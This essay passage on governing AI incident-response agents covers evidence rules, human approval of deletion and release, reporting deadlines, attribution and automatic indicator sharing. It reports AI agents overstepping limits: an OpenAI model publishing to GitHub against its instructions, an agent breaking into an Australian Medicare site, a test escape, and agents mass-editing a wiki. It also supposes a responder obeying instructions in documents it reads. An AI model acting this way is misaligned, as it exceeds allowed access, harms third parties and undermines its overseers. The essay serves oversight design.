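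The proposed Rule 707 would extend the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee responsible for the rule, sets out a revised draft from May 2026. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

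The draft's explanatory note suggests what an AI responder should record. Courts would consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. They would also consider whether the system had been validated in similar circumstances and evaluated by people independent of its developer. Find Evil! could help with independent evaluation, but success on a test disk image is weaker evidence of how a system would perform on a company's live cloud network. According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party relying on the result has not shown that it is reliable, although validation studies with a low error rate may overcome this.

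Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version for comment. A year later the committee revised the text but chose not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at a meeting on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

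Other places may move sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal in Ontario, Canada, that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. A company can log its prompts but may not know how a commercial provider trained its model.

For now, the safest preparation is probably to keep the original evidence and have a qualified person repeat the important steps. That examiner can then testify about the evidence itself, so the AI's conclusion may matter less. To do this, the examiner needs a complete copy, including material the agent ignored. Brezinski and Killalea say that evidence must cover the whole story and not just one perspective, and the other side may be most interested in what the agent left out.

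### Which acts need a person

Evidence can be lost while an AI responder waits for human approval. Suppose malware starts running in a server's memory at 02:10 and erases itself at 02:25, but the analyst on call doesn't answer the phone until 02:50. If the responder needs her approval to copy the memory, the malware will be gone by the time she gives it. If it copies the memory at 02:10 without approval and the alert turns out to be false, the company has only used some storage and perhaps slowed the server for a minute. This is the best argument against requiring approval for every act that affects evidence, and it is convincing for copying.

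It is much less convincing for deletion and release, because waiting a few hours to delete a file or send it to somebody seldom destroys evidence. The six main acts therefore need different rules:

| Act | Who decides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | System | Only the organisation's own machines, within limits set in advance |
| Hash | System | The harness stores the result outside the agent's reach |
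| Parse | System | It works on a second copy, and a person checks important findings |
| Lock | System locks, person unlocks | It locks copies, not folders in use |
| Delete | Person | Someone has checked the need to keep the material |
| Release | Person | Someone has approved the recipient and the contents |

Automatic copying raises privacy problems. A copy of a machine's memory may contain passwords and private messages that would also be valuable to an intruder. Brezinski and Killalea advise against collecting from personal areas without enough reason to suspect a real incident, and against giving people access to information they wouldn't normally see. An organisation can set separate rules for copying and reading. The responder might copy an employee's laptop at night, encrypt the copy, and wait until morning for permission to open it, which delays the analysis but preserves the evidence.

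Parsing, which turns raw data into readable records, can run automatically because a mistake leaves the original intact and a person can repeat the work with another tool. Locking a copy is also low-risk, so Valhuntir's requirement that a person confirm it seems stricter than necessary. Locking a live server's log folder is riskier because the server may then be unable to record what the intruder does next.

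Many systems also delete their logs automatically after a fixed period, such as 30 days, while Mandiant's median espionage case went undiscovered for 122 days. An AI responder should be able to suspend this deletion as soon as it suspects an attack, and a person can decide when to resume it. Suspending deletion can't recover logs that are already gone, so the organisation also has to choose a sensible retention period beforehand.

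Release includes sending evidence to the police, an outside investigator or the provider of a hosted model. Once an outsider has a copy, the organisation can't be sure of getting it back or controlling further copies. The AI responder can automatically transfer evidence to the organisation's own off-site store if people have approved the store in advance, and it may need to when an intruder could erase the local copies. Taking logs from a stranger's machine, as may have happened in the Hugging Face case, also needs a person's decision. NIST (2006) recommends involving legal advisers in forensic work.

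## Who decides what is published, and when

Besides deciding whether to send evidence to outsiders, an organisation has to decide what to tell regulators, customers, other defenders and the public about an incident. An AI responder can draft these statements within seconds of finishing its analysis, and it could also send them if it had access to email.

There are at least five kinds of publication, and they need different rules because some readers need the information much sooner than others and some mistakes are much harder to correct.

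| Publication | Who relies on it | How soon they need it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to a regulator | Officials who supervise the organisation or warn others | Hours to days | A later report can correct it |
| Notice to victims | People and organisations whose data or systems are at risk | As soon as they can protect themselves | A correction can follow, but they may have acted already |
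| Indicators of compromise | Other defenders | Minutes to hours | The sender can revoke them, but some receivers will keep blocking |
| Disclosure of a software flaw | The software's maker, then its users | The maker at once, users usually when a fix exists | A false report wastes the maker's time, and nobody can make true details secret again |
| Public account, perhaps naming an attacker | Customers, investors, journalists, governments | Seldom within hours | A retraction won't reach everyone |

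### Legal deadlines and what starts them

Several laws set deadlines for reporting an incident. The GDPR covers breaches of personal data. The EU's NIS2 directive covers operators of important services such as energy and health care, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. In the United States, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule covers listed companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will cover many operators of critical infrastructure once its detailed rule takes effect.

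| Law | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Main judgement | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Is there a risk to people? If it is high, they must hear too | In force |
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | Is the disruption, loss or harm to others serious enough? | Applies through national laws |
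| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | Is there reliable evidence of exploitation, or is the incident severe? | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026 |
| SEC rule | Deciding that an incident is material | Four business days | Would a reasonable investor think it important? | In force |
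| CIRCIA | Reasonably believing that a covered incident occurred | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | Is the incident substantial? | Not yet in force at the last report |

MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October and that the rule was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for notifying regulators to 96 hours and requiring that notice only when the risk to people is high.

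An AI responder may affect when these deadlines start. The European Data Protection Board's guidance treats an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. Under CIRCIA, a reasonable belief based on facts is enough, according to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*, and the organisation can't wait for the forensic investigation to finish. It is less clear whether a conclusion reached only by software counts as the organisation's belief. Suppose an AI responder reports at 6 p.m. on Friday that an intruder has copied a customer database, and nobody reads the report until 9 a.m. on Monday. If the deadlines started with the report, a 24-hour deadline passed on Saturday evening and only nine hours of a 72-hour deadline remain. A cautious company should probably plan as if the deadlines start when the AI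 reports.

The SEC's disclosure deadline starts when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay. An AI responder can count the stolen files, but the incident's importance to investors may depend on a confidential merger or a contract that a customer is about to renew. The responder probably doesn't know about either, and the people who do would have to make the decision anyway.

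These deadlines are long enough for a human decision if somebody with authority is reachable. Even the 24-hour warning allows 180 times as long as the eight-minute attack that makes it so hard to get approval for containment. Mondaq points out that organisations can lose many of those hours working out who has the authority to decide. They can settle that beforehand, and then a regulator's deadline gives little reason to let an AI responder send the notice alone.

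Waiting can still do harm. The deadlines are upper limits, and both the GDPR and NIS2 require notice without undue delay. The deadlines also apply mainly to notices for officials. A customer whose password has leaked would benefit from hearing within the hour, and another company facing the same intruder may need the intruder's network address within minutes.

### Naming the attacker

The best argument for human authority over publication is that the organisation can't recall what it has published. This matters most for *attribution*, the claim that a particular person, group or system carried out an attack.

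On 16 July, Hugging Face suggested that the unidentified model behind the intrusion was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged an escape from one of its tests, which Hugging Face had not suggested as an explanation. OpenAI described the escape in more detail in August.

Hugging Face had not learned from its logs whose models were responsible. That information was in OpenAI's records, so analysing Hugging Face's logs faster would not necessarily have helped. An AI responder ordered to publish a complete account on 16 July might have guessed at a plausible culprit, such as a criminal group or a foreign government. Leaving the attacker unnamed did little harm, because users could replace their access tokens without knowing who had attacked the company.

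Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a forged trace that pointed to North Korean hackers. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A system that compared the malware with that of known groups and published the closest match could have accused the wrong government, and a later correction might not have undone the diplomatic damage.

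Even an accurate account can do harm if it is published too early, by revealing to the intruder which machines the defenders are watching or naming victims who haven't been told yet. The SEC's rule addresses part of this problem by letting a company delay its disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that publishing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. An AI responder that sees only the network logs can't know about other reasons to wait, such as an arrest the police are planning.

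### OpenAI's model posts to GitHub

In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that could work alone for long periods. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it found a way to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes OpenAI as saying that it paused the model's internal deployment because of incidents like this one. OpenAI later resumed limited use with additional safeguards.

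The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to *Un modello AI di OpenAI ha pubblicato dati su GitHub*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, the project's own instructions led the model to submit its result as a public proposal to change the code. Somebody closed the proposal, but that did not remove the references already made to it in other proposals, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

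An AI incident responder could fail in the same way, although this model was not responding to an incident and a contest result is much less sensitive than a list of breach victims. A responder also reads documents that contain instructions, such as a software project's request that people report problems on its public page. If the responder follows that request instead of its employer's rule, it may publish a flaw before anyone can fix it. The harness should therefore connect the responder to outside sites only through a separate program that holds each message until a person approves it.

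### How long Australia waited to hear

People can also use their authority over publication to delay bad news. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The agent reached internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

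Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The lengths of time below are based on its dates, in Australian time, and the government's public statement on 24 September.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---:|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | At most 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to the agency | At least 29 days |
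| Email to the first time the agency read it | 35.5 hours |
| Email to the website going offline | 5 days 15 hours |
| Email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days |
| Email to the government's public statement | 14 days |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts was a reasonable aim, but the agency, Services Australia, confirmed the flaw only five days after the email, including a weekend and the day and a half before anyone noticed the message. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had learned it was better to inform people with partial information than to wait. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the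 break-in without the email.

The laws in the table above would not clearly have prevented this delay. They mostly require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, and here that organisation didn't know about the incident. OpenAI knew, but its agent was the intruder. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome it, and Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days if it detected such a case.

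The Australian side also had reasons to control publicity. On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. There was a security reason for caution, although the request could also look like an attempt to avoid embarrassment. According to OpenAI's email, the flaw let an outsider run instructions on the server without a password, and the website stayed online until the evening of 15 September. If an AI had published the details on 12 August, anyone could have tried to use the flaw. A private notice that day would have avoided most of the delay without that risk.

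OpenAI did not promptly disclose other cases either. In September, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had seen roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had written to the site. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it.

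OpenAI has since adopted a procedure in which any employee can flag a case and investigators decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The procedure therefore sets no firm deadline for the cases in which an outsider is most likely to need a warning. A separate deadline for privately telling affected outsiders would clearly improve it.

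### Automatic notices and the cost of false ones

An AI that reports to a regulator without asking anyone would stop managers from holding back the news. In the Medicare case, it could have saved at least 29 days if OpenAI's system had recognised the break-in. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, or the time Australian officials took to read the email and tell one another. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public, and an automatic notice to the same address would have waited there too.

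Automatic notices would also produce many false reports. CISA has estimated that about 316,000 organisations could fall under CIRCIA. If an AI responder at each of them sent one false notice a month, the agency would receive about 10,400 a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 200 people working eight hours a day, every day. Genuine warnings could easily get lost among them. Companies that commented on the proposed rule were already worried that its broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with minor reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026).

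A false notice to victims would do more damage. If a bank wrongly warns a million customers that an intruder has their card numbers, many will cancel their cards, and some may ignore the next warning. An intruder could also provoke such notices to distract the bank's staff.

A reasonable compromise is to send a short private notice automatically if a person has had a fair chance to decide and hasn't. A company might let its AI responder prepare the GDPR notice at once, page the responsible manager, and send the notice after 60 hours unless someone has approved, changed or cancelled it. The manager would have to record a reason for cancelling. A person would still control the decision but couldn't delay the notice by doing nothing.

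The automatic version should contain only fixed fields, such as the time, the type of system and a contact number. Free text would let an intruder who had manipulated the model send the regulator a false accusation, and might reveal personal data. CISA's updated reporting form could be a starting point, because its fields for attackers' methods use the standard terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. A program can fill in many of those fields from the logs.

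A company could also send the notice to an independent party that records the date it arrived and opens it only if the company misses a deadline or a dispute arises. The recipient would not have to read thousands of false alarms, and managers would know that an outsider could later prove when their system had raised the alert. The notice would help show that a company had delayed, but while it stayed sealed, the people at risk would still depend on the company to warn them.

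### Flaws found by AI

Sometimes an AI responder finds that the intruder got in through a flaw in somebody else's software. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder privately tells the software's maker, gives it time to write a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

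The right delay depends partly on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies developers giving selected defenders early access to a powerful AI model before releasing it publicly, and notes that delaying disclosure of a software flaw has the same structure. The head start works only if defenders finish protecting themselves before the public release and before attackers get the capability on their own.

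His model assumes that each side has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time. Applied to a software flaw, let *μ* be the daily rate at which users become protected by a fix, *λ* the daily rate at which attackers find the flaw themselves, and *τ* the number of days before publication. The chance that a typical user is protected in time is then

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>).

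If a fix takes an average of 30 days to reach a user, attackers take an average of 60 days to find the flaw, and the finder publishes after 90 days, the user has about a 66 per cent chance of getting the fix before attackers learn of the flaw. If AI helps attackers find the flaw in an average of ten days, that chance falls to 25 per cent, and keeping the flaw secret for 180 days doesn't improve it. Getting the fix to users in an average of five days instead raises it to 67 per cent. These rates are invented, but they suggest that when AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, faster fixes matter more than longer secrecy.

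An AI responder could help by reporting a flaw privately to the maker as soon as it finds it. If attackers have already used the flaw against the responder's own company, waiting for approval leaves other users exposed. But false reports are a serious problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI. The harness could require the responder to reproduce the flaw on a test machine before it contacts the maker. A person should still decide when to publish the technical details, because the timing depends on negotiations with the maker and on how many users have installed the fix.

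### Sharing indicators automatically

Automatic publication makes the most sense for indicators of compromise. Other defenders can use them within minutes, and the message can be short enough for a machine to check. Two standards from OASIS, an international standards body, already support this. STIX is a format for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for exchanging those descriptions over the web.

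Suppose an AI responder finds that malware is contacting a network address. It creates a STIX record containing a pattern such as `[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.5']` and the time from which the pattern is valid. It can also add an expiry time, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a marking that says who may see the record. The responder sends the record to a collection on a TAXII server. Other organisations' software checks the collection at regular intervals, downloads new records, and either blocks the address or alerts an analyst, depending on local rules.

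Sharing an intruder's address immediately can prevent many attacks when the intruder uses the same address against many targets. At ten attacks an hour, a six-hour wait for approval lets the intruder attack 60 organisations before any of them is warned. If the sender shares the address at once and the others check every five minutes, the number falls to about one. The benefit disappears if the intruder changes addresses faster than the others check. Hugging Face's intruder kept moving the channel it used to control its programs, so an address from the morning may have been useless by the afternoon.

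Hugging Face's intruder also ran that channel through public services, so an AI responder that automatically shared every address the intruder had contacted might have told other companies to block sites their own staff used. Something similar happened with Italy's Piracy Shield, a system for blocking illegal streaming. Internet providers have 30 minutes to block any address it lists. In October 2024, it listed an address that Google Drive used to deliver files, and people across Italy lost access for hours.

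The break-even rule for containment applies here if *W* includes the losses of everyone who receives the indicator. Suppose 1,000 organisations subscribe, and a correct indicator prevents $400,000 of damage among them. If wrongly blocking an obscure address costs each subscriber $200, *W* is $200,000, and automatic sharing is worthwhile when the indicator is more than about 33 per cent likely to be correct. If the address belongs to a popular cloud service and wrongly blocking it costs each subscriber $5,000, *W* is $5 million and the threshold rises to about 93 per cent.

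An organisation can therefore authorise the sharing of some indicators in advance and hold back others. It might let its AI responder share the hash of a program it has seen stealing passwords, after checking that the hash doesn't belong to ordinary software. A person would decide whether to share the addresses of well-known shared services, as well as email addresses and file names, which can identify a victim. This is more permissive than the earlier scoring example, which left all sharing of indicators to a person.

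Receivers can reduce the harm further by blocking only high-confidence indicators and using the rest only to raise alerts. An expiry time also helps, because a STIX indicator without one stays valid indefinitely. The sender can withdraw a mistaken record by issuing a new version marked as revoked, but this works only if each receiver's software also removes the address from its firewall.

Copies are harder to deal with. If five security companies download the mistaken address and republish it in their feeds under their own names, a sixth company may count them as five independent confirmations. Revoking the original does not remove the copies, so each company has to find and withdraw its own.
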